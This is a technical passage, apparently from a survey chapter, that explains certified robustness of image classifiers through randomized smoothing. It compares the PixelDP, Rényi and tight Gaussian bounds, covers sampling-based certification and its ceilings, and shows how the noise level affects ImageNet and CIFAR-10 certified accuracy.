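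The first row is the best possible case. When the winner averages 1 and every rival 0, the condition reduces to $1>(1+e^{\epsilon})\delta$. The radius is largest at $\epsilon=1$, where $\delta$ can approach $1/(1+e)\approx0.269$. Substituting these values gives

$$L_{\max}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/0.269)}}\approx0.57\,\sigma.$$

So no image can have a certified radius above about 0.57σ, however good the network is. The reported CIFAR-10 results fit this limit. The network built for $L=0.3$ overtakes the one built for $L=0.1$ at a radius of 0.14, almost exactly where the $L=0.1$ network's certified accuracy must fall to zero under the formula.

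The limit comes from the proof, not from the robustness of a perfect classifier. Gaussian noise can reach every point in the space, although distant points are very unlikely. If the top class's true average score under the noise is 1, the network must give it a score of 1 almost everywhere, so no perturbation, however large, can change the smoothed classifier's answer. The true radius is therefore infinite, but PixelDP certifies only 0.57σ.

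### Placing the noise so that network size does not matter

Any computation on the output of a differentially private algorithm is also differentially private, with the same $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. This property is called post-processing. Let $h$ be the part of the network after the noise. The final scores fall in a set $S$ exactly when the noisy values fall in the set of values that $h$ maps into $S$. The privacy inequality holds for every set of noisy values, including that one, so it also holds for the final scores.

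This property is why PixelDP could handle ImageNet. The methods in the previous section had to follow a perturbation through every layer, whereas PixelDP needs only the sensitivity of the layers before the noise. The proof holds for whatever layers come after the noise, so they can have any depth and any activation function, and can include batch normalisation. The only structural requirement is that no skip connection carries values from before the noise to a layer after it, because those values would reach the output without noise.

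The simplest place to add the noise is the image itself, where the sensitivity $\Delta$ is 1 by definition. The noise can also be added after the first convolution, a linear operation with weight matrix $W$. The convolution's sensitivity to ℓ2 changes is the largest singular value of $W$, the greatest factor by which $W$ can stretch any vector.

Adding noise after the first layer complicates training. The network has to be trained with the noise, because Lecuyer and colleagues got almost no certified accuracy when they trained without it. But ordinary training would then enlarge the weights before the noise until the noise became negligible by comparison. Accuracy would recover, but $\Delta$ would grow with the weights and the guarantee would be lost. To prevent this, they use the procedure from Parseval networks to adjust the weights of the layer before the noise after each training step,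 keeping $\Delta$ at or below 1. They don't constrain the layers after the noise.

For ImageNet, PixelDP added the noise inside a separate small autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input and often used to remove noise from images. The encoder had three convolutional layers, with 32, 32 and 64 filters, and the decoder reused the encoder's weights. The noise entered after the first convolution, and the autoencoder's output went to Inception-v3, a large ImageNet classifier that Google had already trained. By the post-processing property of differential privacy, the guarantee extends through the rest of the autoencoder and all of Inception-v3.

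The arrangement also saved most of the training. The autoencoder is much smaller than the classifier and can be trained on its own. Inception-v3 then needed only 20,000 steps of fine-tuning to adapt to the autoencoder's imperfect reconstructions, with the autoencoder's weights held fixed. Lecuyer and colleagues describe this as instrumental in scaling to ImageNet. The first certified ImageNet classifier therefore depended on reusing an existing network with little extra training, as well as on the new proof.

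PixelDP's noise adds very little to training time. On CIFAR-10, a training step took 0.66 seconds with PixelDP and 0.65 without it. Each step draws noise once and uses the ordinary training loss, without running an attack or computing a bound.

### Results on ImageNet

Lecuyer and colleagues built three ImageNet classifiers for different values of $L$. The noise levels and the largest possible radii in the table follow from the formulas above.

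| Built for | σ | Accuracy | Reported certified accuracy | Largest possible radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 0 | 77.5% | none | none |
| L = 0.1 | 0.25 | 68.3% | 59% at 0.09 | 0.145 |
| L = 0.3 | 0.76 | 57.7% | 40% at 0.2 | 0.43 |
| L = 1.0 | 2.54 | 37.7% | not stated | 1.45 |

The paper's summary of results gives 60% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.1 for the first of these networks, apparently rounded from 59% at 0.09. The noise and the autoencoder lowered that network's accuracy by 9.2 percentage points, to 68.3%, but it could certify 86% of its correct answers (59 of the 68.3 points). The $L=0.3$ network could certify 69% of its correct answers at a radius of 0.2.

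Even the network trained with the most noise, whose standard deviation was two and a half times the full range from black to white, classified more than a third of the images correctly. This is probably partly because the noise is added after the first convolution, which combines many neighbouring pixels. Noise with the same σ might reduce accuracy more if it were added directly to the pixels, so these σ values are only roughly comparable with those of later methods that add noise to the image.

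The classifiers did much better against a real attack than their certificates guaranteed. Lecuyer and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test images with a method by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which searches for a small perturbation that changes the label. Random noise can mislead this search, so they averaged the search direction over 20 noise draws at every step. At an attack size of 0.5, accuracy fell to 11% for the undefended network but stayed above 60% for the $L=0.1$ network. At 1.5, the undefended network classified no images correctly, while the $L=0.1$ network scored 30% and the $L=0.3$ network more than 39%.

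An attack of size 0.5 is more than three times the largest radius the proof can certify for the $L=0.1$ network, so the network's worst-case accuracy at that size could be anywhere from zero to a little over 60%. A perfect classifier has an infinite radius, which suggests that at least part of this gap came from the proof, although a better attack could also have narrowed it.

### Estimating the averages

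The robustness condition uses expected scores, which nobody can compute exactly for a network as complicated as Inception-v3. PixelDP estimates them by averaging over many draws of noise and puts a confidence interval around each average. It then requires the condition to hold with the top class's score at the lower end of its interval and the runner-up's at the upper end. All the failure probability in a PixelDP certificate comes from this estimation, and more draws reduce it.

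One option for the interval is Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far the average of values between 0 and 1 can stray from the truth. With $n$ draws, $K$ classes and confidence $\eta$, the margin on each side is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2K}{1-\eta}}.$$

With 300 draws, 1,000 classes and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.13. This matters when the condition multiplies the runner-up's score by up to 7.39. Even if the winner scored 1 in every draw, the proof would have to use scores of 0.87 for the winner and 0.13 for a rival, and the largest radius for the $L=0.1$ network would fall from 0.145 to about 0.083. That is less than the 0.09 at which the network's 59% is reported, so that figure must rest on more draws, a lower confidence level or a tighter interval. Lecuyer and colleagues offer a tighter interval, the empirical Bernstein bound, which narrows when scores vary little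 between draws.

They also tried replacing the scores with votes, so that each run gives 1 to its top class and 0 to the others. This raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, because votes push the averages further apart and vote counts allow a tighter interval, the Clopper–Pearson interval. Accuracy under attack was slightly lower with votes, and the main results use scores.

Lecuyer and colleagues typically needed about 300 draws for a certificate. One run took 0.01 seconds and 300 took 0.42, or 42 times as long. They do not say which network they timed, so these figures may not apply to Inception-v3. If they do, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test images would take about six hours on one machine, compared with 64 days for Cohen and colleagues' later method. Without a certificate, 25 draws were enough to identify the top class, with a threefold overhead.

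Sampling also carries a small risk that an unlucky set of draws will produce a false certificate. An attacker can submit the same image many times to get more chances of this happening, and an attacker who controlled the source of randomness could do more damage.

### Weak guarantees against ℓ∞ attacks

In principle, PixelDP also covers ℓ∞ attacks. The noise formula then depends on the largest ℓ2 change that such an attack can cause in the pre-noise values, which is hard to compute tightly even for one linear layer. As one substitute, Lecuyer and colleagues use the ordinary ℓ2 sensitivity multiplied by the square root of the number of input values.

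For a 299×299 colour image, that square root is 518. Protecting against a change of one brightness step per value would take as much noise as protecting against an ℓ2 attack of size 518/255, or about 2.0. That would require a σ of about 5.2, twice the level that cut ImageNet accuracy to 37.7%.

The problem shows up on much smaller images. On handwritten digits, Wong and Kolter had certified accuracy above 90% against ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.1. An ℓ2 guarantee would need a radius of 2.8 to cover the same attacks, but a PixelDP network reached 91.6% certified accuracy only at a radius of 0.19. On CIFAR-10, PixelDP was also less accurate under actual ℓ∞ attacks than an adversarially trained network from Aleksander Madry's group. It was 8 percentage points behind at an attack size of 0.01, and at 0.06 its accuracy was zero, compared with 22% for Madry's network.

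Wong and Kolter trained their network specifically against ℓ∞ attacks, so converting their guarantee to an ℓ2 radius favours them. Lecuyer and colleagues do not dispute the result, though. They conclude that a practical ℓ∞ defence would need tighter bounds and limit their main claims to ℓ2.

### The "first" and "only" claims

By 2018, several groups had already randomised their networks as a defence. Liu and colleagues added noise at every layer and averaged many runs, much as PixelDP does, and observed better robustness but had no proof of it. Attackers broke two other defences, which according to Lecuyer and colleagues added too little noise for the sensitivity of their networks. PixelDP contributed a formula for how much noise to add and a proof that adding it in one place is enough.

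Lecuyer and colleagues word PixelDP's claim to be first in different ways. In the abstract, they call it "the first certified defense that both scales to large networks and datasets" and applies to arbitrary types of model. In the results section, they claim more cautiously that, to their knowledge, PixelDP is the first defence with certified accuracy under ℓ2 attacks on datasets of ImageNet's size and for networks as large as Inception. In slides for a 2019 talk, they shortened this to "first provable guarantees for large models on ImageNet", without the restriction to ℓ2. The version in the results section is the easiest to defend, because the closest rival, Gowal and colleagues' network, has guarantees only against ℓ∞ attacks.

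The statement by Li and colleagues that PixelDP was the only method with non-trivial ImageNet bounds dates from the May 2019 revision of their paper, so the first version, posted in September 2018 as *Second-Order Adversarial Attack and Certifiable Robustness*, is not a source for it. A later revision discusses Cohen and colleagues' tighter bound, but its ImageNet graph compares Li and colleagues' method only with PixelDP.

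Cohen and colleagues make a similar claim about the whole family of randomized smoothing methods, which includes PixelDP. Their claim remained true after PixelDP was no longer the only method with certified results on ImageNet, because the new results also came from adding noise and averaging.

Li and colleagues call PixelDP's bound scalable but "loose", and not comparable with the best results on small datasets. Results on handwritten digits support this assessment. PixelDP certified 65% of the images at a radius of 0.39, while a cascade by Wong and colleagues certified 74.6% at 1.58, about four times the radius.

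The comparison on CIFAR-10 is less clear. PixelDP certified about 60% of images at a radius of 0.1, with 87% accuracy on clean images. The best single network from Wong and colleagues certified 53% at 0.14, but its accuracy on clean images was only 61.2%. PixelDP could use a much larger network, which made up for some of the looseness of its bound. To remove the effect of the network, Li and colleagues compared PixelDP's bound with their own on the same pairs of top scores, choosing the best $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ for PixelDP each time. When the top score was far ahead of the second, their bound gave a radius more than twice as large for the same noise.

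## Larger radii from the same noise (September 2018 to February 2019)

PixelDP's cap of 0.57σ comes from its proof, so a better proof could certify larger radii with the same network and noise. A better proof appeared in September 2018, and a stronger one in February 2019. Both use only two numbers about an image: $p_A$, the probability that the base classifier returns its most likely class on a noisy copy, and $p_B$, the probability that it returns the runner-up.

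### The Rényi bound

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Second-Order Adversarial Attack and Certifiable Robustness*, came to certificates by way of an attack. On handwritten digits, their attack pushed the accuracy of an adversarially trained network below that of an undefended one, and they concluded that any defence without a proof might fail the same way. They kept PixelDP's Gaussian noise but replaced $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ with the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For distributions $Q$ and $P$ and an order $\lambda>1$, it is

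$$D_\lambda(Q\|P)=\frac{1}{\lambda-1}\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\!\left[\left(\frac{Q(z)}{P(z)}\right)^{\lambda}\right].$$

The ratio $Q(z)/P(z)$ is how many times more likely the outcome $z$ is under $Q$ than under $P$. If the distributions are identical, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to outcomes with a high ratio. PixelDP has to cap this ratio at $e^\epsilon$ and account for the tails of the bell curve with $\delta$. The Rényi divergence instead averages over the whole curve, weighting the tails by their small probability.

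The proof compares two divergences. The first is between the noisy copies of the original image and those of the attacked image. These are two Gaussian clouds with the same σ and centres a distance $L$ apart, and their divergence is exactly $\lambda L^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Running the network on both clouds cannot increase it, so the two sets of votes differ by at most this amount. The second is the smallest divergence that would give the votes a different winner. The cheapest way to unseat the winner is a tie between the top two classes, and Li and colleagues calculate what that tie costs. If the attack is too short to pay for it, the prediction stays the same. The certified radius is therefore

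$$R=\sigma\sqrt{\sup_{\lambda>1}\;-\frac{2}{\lambda}\ln\bigl(1-p_A-p_B+2M_\lambda\bigr)},\qquad M_\lambda=\left(\frac{p_A^{1-\lambda}+p_B^{1-\lambda}}{2}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\lambda}}.$$

$M_\lambda$ is a kind of average of $p_A$ and $p_B$ that leans towards the smaller one. At $\lambda=2$ it is the harmonic mean. If $p_A=p_B$, the logarithm is zero and so is the radius. As $p_A$ approaches 1, the radius grows without limit, unlike PixelDP's, which is capped.

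The bound is still not the best possible, because the proof assumes the attacker can use the full difference between the distributions of noisy images. The network reduces each continuous distribution to a few vote shares, which loses information, so the vote shares differ by less than the distributions do.

### Stability training

A certificate needs a base classifier that recognises noisy images. PixelDP simply trains on them. Li and colleagues used stability training, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues had proposed in 2016 for ordinary image noise. It computes the usual loss $L_0$ on the clean image $x$, then adds a penalty if the network's class probabilities on a noisy copy $x'$ differ from those on $x$:

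$$L=L_0-\gamma\sum_j P(y_j\mid x)\,\ln P(y_j\mid x').$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training takes about twice as long as usual, which is still much faster than adversarial training.

On CIFAR-10, the stability-trained network was more accurate under Li and colleagues' attack than either PixelDP or the adversarially trained network from Madry's group. The proof doesn't affect accuracy under attack, so this gain came from the network and its training. It's hard to say how much the stability penalty contributed, because the comparison used PixelDP's published results instead of retraining the same network with and without the penalty.

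On the ImageNet graph in the May 2019 revision, Li and colleagues' certified accuracy lies above PixelDP's.

### The worst possible base classifier

Cohen and colleagues skipped the general-purpose measures of distance and asked the question directly. Suppose that all anyone knows about the base classifier is its vote shares on the original image. Among all the classifiers with those shares, which one loses the most votes when the attacker moves the image? If even that classifier keeps its answer, every other one does too. The resulting radius is

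$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)\approx 2.33$, because the variable falls below 0 with probability 0.5 and below 2.33 with probability 0.99.

With two classes, $p_B=1-p_A$ and the formula becomes $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The proof for this case starts with a fixed attack $\delta$. The noisy copies form a cloud around $x$ before the attack and an identical cloud around $x+\delta$ after it. At a point $z$, the density of the shifted cloud divided by that of the original is

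$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta^T(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This ratio depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of the attack, and it grows as $z$ moves further in that direction.

The worst classifier assigns class A to a region that holds a share $p_A$ of the original cloud and as little as possible of the shifted one. That region is filled with the lowest-ratio points first, starting far behind the image and stopping at a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. Any other region with the same share of the original cloud replaces some points behind the boundary with points ahead of it. The points ahead have a higher ratio, so the other region holds more of the shifted cloud. Statisticians call this argument the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful test for telling two distributions apart.

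So the worst case is a linear classifier. Its boundary lies at a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ ahead of $x$, because that is where a flat cut leaves a share $p_A$ of the cloud behind it. The attack moves the centre of the cloud towards the boundary by $\|\delta\|$, and class A's share falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

This is above one half for as long as the centre has not reached the boundary, which means $\|\delta\|<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

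With more than two classes, the worst-case classifier also has a second flat boundary, further along the direction of the attack, and assigns everything beyond it to the runner-up. An attack can raise the runner-up's share to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\|\delta\|/\sigma)$. Setting this equal to the winner's lowest share gives the general formula for the radius.

The result has an equivalent form that Alexander Levine's and Hadi Salman's groups published later in 2019. If $p(x)$ is the probability of a class under noise, then $\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$. Under the earlier rule for networks with Lipschitz constant $K$, a lead of $m$ certifies a radius of $m/(2K)$. Setting $m=\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ and $K=1/\sigma$ gives Cohen and colleagues' radius. With σ = 0.25, $K$ is at most 4 on this transformed scale, however many layers the network has.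 The Lipschitz form also applies to averages of any score between 0 and 1, so it would have worked for PixelDP's averaged scores as well as for votes.

### What "tight" means

Cohen and colleagues prove that their bound is tight. If $p_A+p_B\le1$, then for every perturbation longer than $R$, some base classifier with the same vote shares has a smoothed version that changes its answer. Nobody can therefore certify a larger radius from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone. The proof also shows that the perturbations the vote shares can rule out form exactly an ℓ2 ball, which is why these certificates are naturally ℓ2 certificates.

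$R$ is tight given the information used, but a successful attack just beyond $R$ may not exist for a given network. If the base classifier is linear with two classes, such an attack does exist, because $R$ is then the distance to the decision boundary. For other classifiers, the true radius can be much larger. Cohen and colleagues construct an extreme case in which the input is a single number. With σ = 1, suppose the classifier answers "no" between −0.61 and 0.61 and "yes" everywhere else. At 0, about 54% of the noisy copies get "yes". That share only grows as the input moves away from 0 in either direction, so the smoothed answer is "yes" everywhere and the true radius is infinite. The formula uses only the 54% vote at 0, so it certifies a radius of 0.1.

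A method that used more information about the network than the two vote shares could therefore certify a larger radius. But the theorem rules out another improvement like the one Li and colleagues made to PixelDP, where a better proof gave a larger radius from the same two numbers.

### The same votes under all three bounds

For an image with $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, both assumed to be known exactly, PixelDP's condition gives the largest radius at $\epsilon=1$, the highest value it permits. The largest allowed $\delta$ is then $(0.99-7.39\times0.01)/3.72=0.246$, and the radius is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/0.246)}=0.55\sigma$. The Rényi bound gives its largest radius at an order of about 1.4, where $M_\lambda=0.039$ and the radius is $\sigma\sqrt{(2/1.4)\times2.55}=1.91\sigma$. The tight bound gives $\frac{\sigma}{2}(2.33+2.33)=2.33\sigma$. The table gives the radii for other votes.

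| $p_A$ | $p_B$ | PixelDP | Rényi bound | Tight bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.06σ | 0.20σ | 0.25σ |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.24σ | 0.67σ | 0.84σ |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.55σ | 1.91σ | 2.33σ |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.57σ | 2.58σ | 3.09σ |

(Anyone recomputing the Rényi column should take the formula from Li and colleagues, because Cohen and colleagues' restatement misprints an exponent.)

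Most of the improvement came from the September 2018 paper. Its radii are about four fifths of the best possible ones in every row, while PixelDP's are between a fifth and just over a quarter. The tight bound increased the radii by roughly another quarter, with a much simpler formula and a proof that they could not be improved further.

Cohen and colleagues also applied all three bounds to the same votes from one ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25, so the results differed only because of the bounds. Their tight bound certified the most images. It gave 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, whereas PixelDP's bound cannot certify any image beyond 0.14 at this noise level. PixelDP's own ImageNet network, with about the same noise and nearly the same accuracy on clean images, had 59% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.09.

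The new bound also changed the comparison with Wong and colleagues' convex relaxation, which had been unclear on CIFAR-10. Cohen and colleagues smoothed the small residual network that Wong and colleagues had used, and it had higher certified accuracy than the convex relaxation at all but the smallest radii. A smoothed 110-layer network had higher certified accuracy at every radius. One remaining advantage of the convex relaxation is that its certificates involve no sampling.

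### From votes to a certificate

Cohen and colleagues estimate $p_A$ from a sample of votes, with a procedure that they call CERTIFY.

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and note the most frequent class.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. From the count, calculate a lower limit on $p_A$ that is correct with probability at least 99.9%, using the Clopper–Pearson interval.
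4. If the lower limit is above one half, return the class and the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, with the lower limit in place of $p_A$. Otherwise, abstain.

CERTIFY uses the first batch only to pick a candidate class, and estimates that class's share of the votes from a second batch. If it used the same votes for both, it could pick a class whose share was inflated by chance, and the confidence interval would no longer be valid. Picking the wrong class doesn't weaken the guarantee, because that class will usually have a true share below one half, and CERTIFY then abstains.

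The large second batch takes 110 seconds per image, but with that many samples, uncertainty about $p_A$ reduces the radius very little. If 99,000 of the 100,000 votes go to the candidate, the lower limit on $p_A$ is about 0.989 and the radius is 2.29σ, compared with 2.33σ if $p_A$ were known to be 0.99.

Instead of estimating $p_B$, CERTIFY assumes the worst case, in which every vote not cast for the winner went to a single rival. Cohen and colleagues defend this shortcut by observing that most of the remaining votes usually go to one runner-up. The shortcut still loses some certifications on a task with 1,000 classes. An image with 45% of its votes for the winner and at most 5% for any other class would get a radius of 0.76σ under the full formula, and even PixelDP's bound would give it 0.35σ. CERTIFY abstains on this image, which therefore counts as an error at every radius, including zero.

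Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being false, so the expected number of false certificates among 500 images is at most 0.5. Cohen and colleagues give a correction that turns the observed percentage into a lower limit for the whole test set. At 99.9% confidence, it lowers the 49% figure to 48%. The correction accounts only for the randomness of the noise, not for the larger uncertainty from testing so few images.

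A system that needs an answer without a radius can use far fewer samples. The companion procedure, PREDICT, counts the votes and tests whether the top class leads the second by more than chance would explain. If not, it abstains. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it gave these results:

| Noisy copies | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
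| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

With 100 noisy copies of an image, a prediction takes 0.15 seconds. Most of the abstentions with 100 copies are on images that the smoothed classifier would have got wrong, so using more copies improves accuracy little.

However, abstention leaves a gap in the guarantee. The certificate covers the smoothed classifier's true majority, and an attacker can stay inside the certified radius while pushing the vote close to 50–50. The majority is unchanged, but a finite sample can no longer detect it, so PREDICT abstains. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a clear lead. If the winner has to keep 60% of the votes, which is enough for 1,000 samples to identify it almost every time, the radius for $p_A=0.99$ falls from 2.33σ to 2.07σ. That seems a small reduction to accept for a system that has to keep working under attack.

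### The sampling ceiling

Even a perfect classifier gets a limited radius from a finite sample. Suppose that all $n$ votes agree. If the true share is $p$, this happens with probability $p^n$. With a permitted failure probability of $\alpha$, the sample can rule out only values of $p$ for which $p^n<\alpha$, so the lower limit on $p_A$ is $\alpha^{1/n}$. The largest radius that $n$ samples can certify is therefore

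$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right).$$

For $\alpha=0.001$, the ceiling rises very slowly:

| Samples | Lower limit on $p_A$ | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

The tails of a Gaussian thin out so fast that each further increase in radius requires many more samples than the last. On Cohen and colleagues' hardware, a million samples would take 18 minutes per image. Raising the ceiling to 5σ would take 24 million samples and more than seven hours. Changing the failure probability has much less effect. Cutting it a hundredfold, to $\alpha=0.00001$, lowers the ceiling at 100,000 samples only from 3.81σ to 3.68σ.

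In every graph of certified accuracy from this method, the curve declines gradually as the radius grows, then drops straight to zero because of the ceiling. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 samples, the drop comes at a radius of 0.95. Images certified just below that radius may be robust at much larger ones, but 100,000 samples are too few to certify them there. PixelDP's limit of 0.57σ produces a similar drop, but no number of samples can raise it.

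### A privacy bound after all

Cohen and colleagues dropped the name PixelDP because their analysis no longer involved differential privacy. In 2024, Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, including Mathias Lécuyer, the first author of the PixelDP paper, derived the tight radius from a newer definition of differential privacy, called f-differential privacy, in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*.

This definition measures privacy by how well an observer can do at a guessing game. The observer sees one output and has to guess whether the input was $x$ or a nearby $x'$. A false alarm is a guess of $x'$ when the input was $x$, and a miss is the reverse. The function $f$ gives the lowest possible miss rate for each false-alarm rate $t$. For Gaussian noise and inputs a distance $r$ apart, it is

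$$G(t)=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-t)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

One strategy in this game is to guess $x'$ whenever the base classifier votes for any class except the winner. On $x$, this raises a false alarm with probability $1-p_A$. On $x'$, it misses whenever the vote is for the winner. No strategy can miss less often than $G$ allows, so the winner's share on $x'$ is at least $G(1-p_A)=\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma)$, the same share it keeps under the worst linear classifier. The same step for the runner-up completes the formula for $R$. The two proofs agree because both depend on how well the best possible test can tell two Gaussian distributions apart.

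PixelDP's small radii therefore came from its $(\epsilon,\delta)$ accounting, not from treating robustness as a privacy problem. In the example with $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, the tight radius is 2.33σ. After an attack of that size, the region farthest along the attack's direction that holds 1% of the original cloud holds 50% of the shifted one, and at the region's edge the shifted cloud is 15 times as dense as the original. Setting $e^\epsilon=15$ gives $\delta=0.5-15\times0.01=0.35$, and the privacy inequality then limits the runner-up's probability to $15\times0.01+0.35=0.5$. The tight bound also stops at this tie, so a suitable pair of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ gives the full tight radius on this image.

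PixelDP could not use that pair, because its textbook noise formula requires $\epsilon\le1$ and $e^\epsilon=15$ means $\epsilon=2.7$. The formula also overstates $\delta$ for smaller values of $\epsilon$. Putting the smallest valid $\delta$ into PixelDP's robustness condition would raise the radius in this example from 0.55σ to about 1.3σ. The rest of the loss comes from the condition itself, which divides the winner's share by $e^\epsilon$. When the votes for an image are nearly unanimous, limiting how much the few votes against the winner can grow works much better.

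The privacy version also covers classifiers that process the image in several noisy steps, each of which can depend on the previous one. Cohen and colleagues' proof does not directly cover these. Lyu and colleagues show that two steps with noise of $\sqrt2\,\sigma$ each give the same radius as one step with noise of σ. They use the first step to choose which parts of the image matter and the second to classify those parts with less noise. The reduction in noise works only against ℓ∞ attacks, and on ImageNet it raised certified accuracy by up to 1.6 percentage points over ordinary smoothing.

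## How the noise level sets the certified bound (2019 to 2026)

With a tight bound available, the main choice left is the noise level σ. The certified radius is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, so doubling the noise would double the radius if the votes stayed the same. But noisier images are harder to recognise, so the winner's vote share $p_A$ falls. For an invented image, the two effects might work out like this:

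| σ | $p_A$ | $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ | Certified radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 2.05 | 0.51 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Doubling σ increases the radius only if $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ stays above half its previous value. For this image, the top class receives 98% of the votes at σ = 0.25, so the radius grows at σ = 0.5 if that class receives more than 85%. It receives 90%, and the radius grows. Growing again at σ = 1.0 would require more than 74%, but the top class receives only 65%, so the radius shrinks.

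### When more noise helps

For a linear base classifier with two classes, the two effects cancel exactly, because the radius equals the distance to the boundary at every noise level. The choice of σ matters because the boundaries of real networks are not flat.

More noise increases the certified radius when the wrong answers near an image take up little space. Suppose a network is right everywhere except in a thin layer between 0.10 and 0.12 away from the image in one direction. A perturbation of just over 0.10 fools the unsmoothed network, and smoothing with almost no noise certifies a radius of only 0.10. With σ = 0.25, about 2.9% of the noisy copies land in the layer and the radius is 0.47. With σ = 0.5, only 1.6% land there and the radius is 1.08.

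More noise reduces the certified radius when the correct class covers a limited region. Suppose the input is a single number and the correct class covers only the values from −1 to 1. At the centre, the radius is 0.96 with σ = 0.25, 0.85 with σ = 0.5 and 0.48 with σ = 1.0. With σ = 1.5, more than half of the noisy copies fall outside the interval, so the smoothed classifier never returns this class.

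Classes with compact regions therefore lose accuracy first. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, credit this observation to Jeet Mohapatra and colleagues and regard the uneven loss as a fairness problem. In their own CIFAR-10 experiments, the standard deviation of accuracy across the ten classes rose from 7.6 percentage points at σ = 0.12 to 9.7 at σ = 0.25 and 12.2 at σ = 0.5.

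### Results on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 at each of three noise levels and certified each model on the same 500 test images. The table gives the certified accuracy in per cent, which at radius 0 is ordinary accuracy.

| σ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
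| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 |

Raising the noise from the lowest level to the highest reduces ordinary accuracy by 23 percentage points. But the σ = 1.0 classifier certifies 12% of the images at a radius of 3.0, where the other two certify none.

The same figures show that fewer images get near-unanimous correct votes as the noise increases. A radius of 2σ requires the winning class to get about 97.7% of the votes. At σ = 0.25, that radius is 0.5, and 49% of the images reach it with the correct class. The share falls to 37% at σ = 0.5 (radius 1.0), then by about half to 19% at σ = 1.0 (radius 2.0).

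The summary table at the front of the paper mistakenly attributes the 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 to the σ = 0.50 classifier, which has 57% ordinary accuracy. That classifier cannot certify a radius of 2.0 because sampling limits its radius to 3.81σ, or about 1.90. The table in the appendix correctly gives 0% for it at that radius and 19% for the σ = 1.00 classifier, whose ordinary accuracy is 44%. Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, recertified the same networks and got a best result of 19.4% at radius 2.0. The error matters when choosing a noise level because it overstates the ordinary accuracy available with that guarantee by 13 points.

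### The abrupt drops to zero

The ceiling also explains the other zeros in the table. Súkeník and colleagues call the sudden drops it causes "certified accuracy waterfalls". With σ = 0.5, certified accuracy is 29% at a radius of 1.5 and zero at 2.0. With σ = 1.0, the ceiling is 3.81, and Alfarra and colleagues found certified accuracy of 8.6% at a radius of 3.5 and zero at 4.0.

On ImageNet, which σ looks best depends largely on this ceiling. At every radius in the table, the smallest σ whose ceiling is above that radius has the highest certified accuracy. The σ = 0.5 classifier is 8 points more accurate than the σ = 1.0 classifier at a radius of 0.5, 4 points at 1.0 and 3 points at 1.5, but its ceiling is below 2.0. Certifying a radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.5 would take about 218,000 unanimous votes, a little over twice the number that Cohen and colleagues used. With that many votes, some of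 the 29% of images certified at 1.5 might also be certified at 2.0, but the shrinking gap suggests that a larger σ would eventually do better at larger radii even without the ceiling.

The CIFAR-10 results in the same paper show that a classifier trained with more noise can certify more images even well below the ceiling of one trained with less. At a radius of 1.5, the σ = 1.0 classifier certifies 14% of the images, while the σ = 0.5 classifier, whose ceiling is 1.90, certifies only 8%.

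### Training at the noise level used for certification

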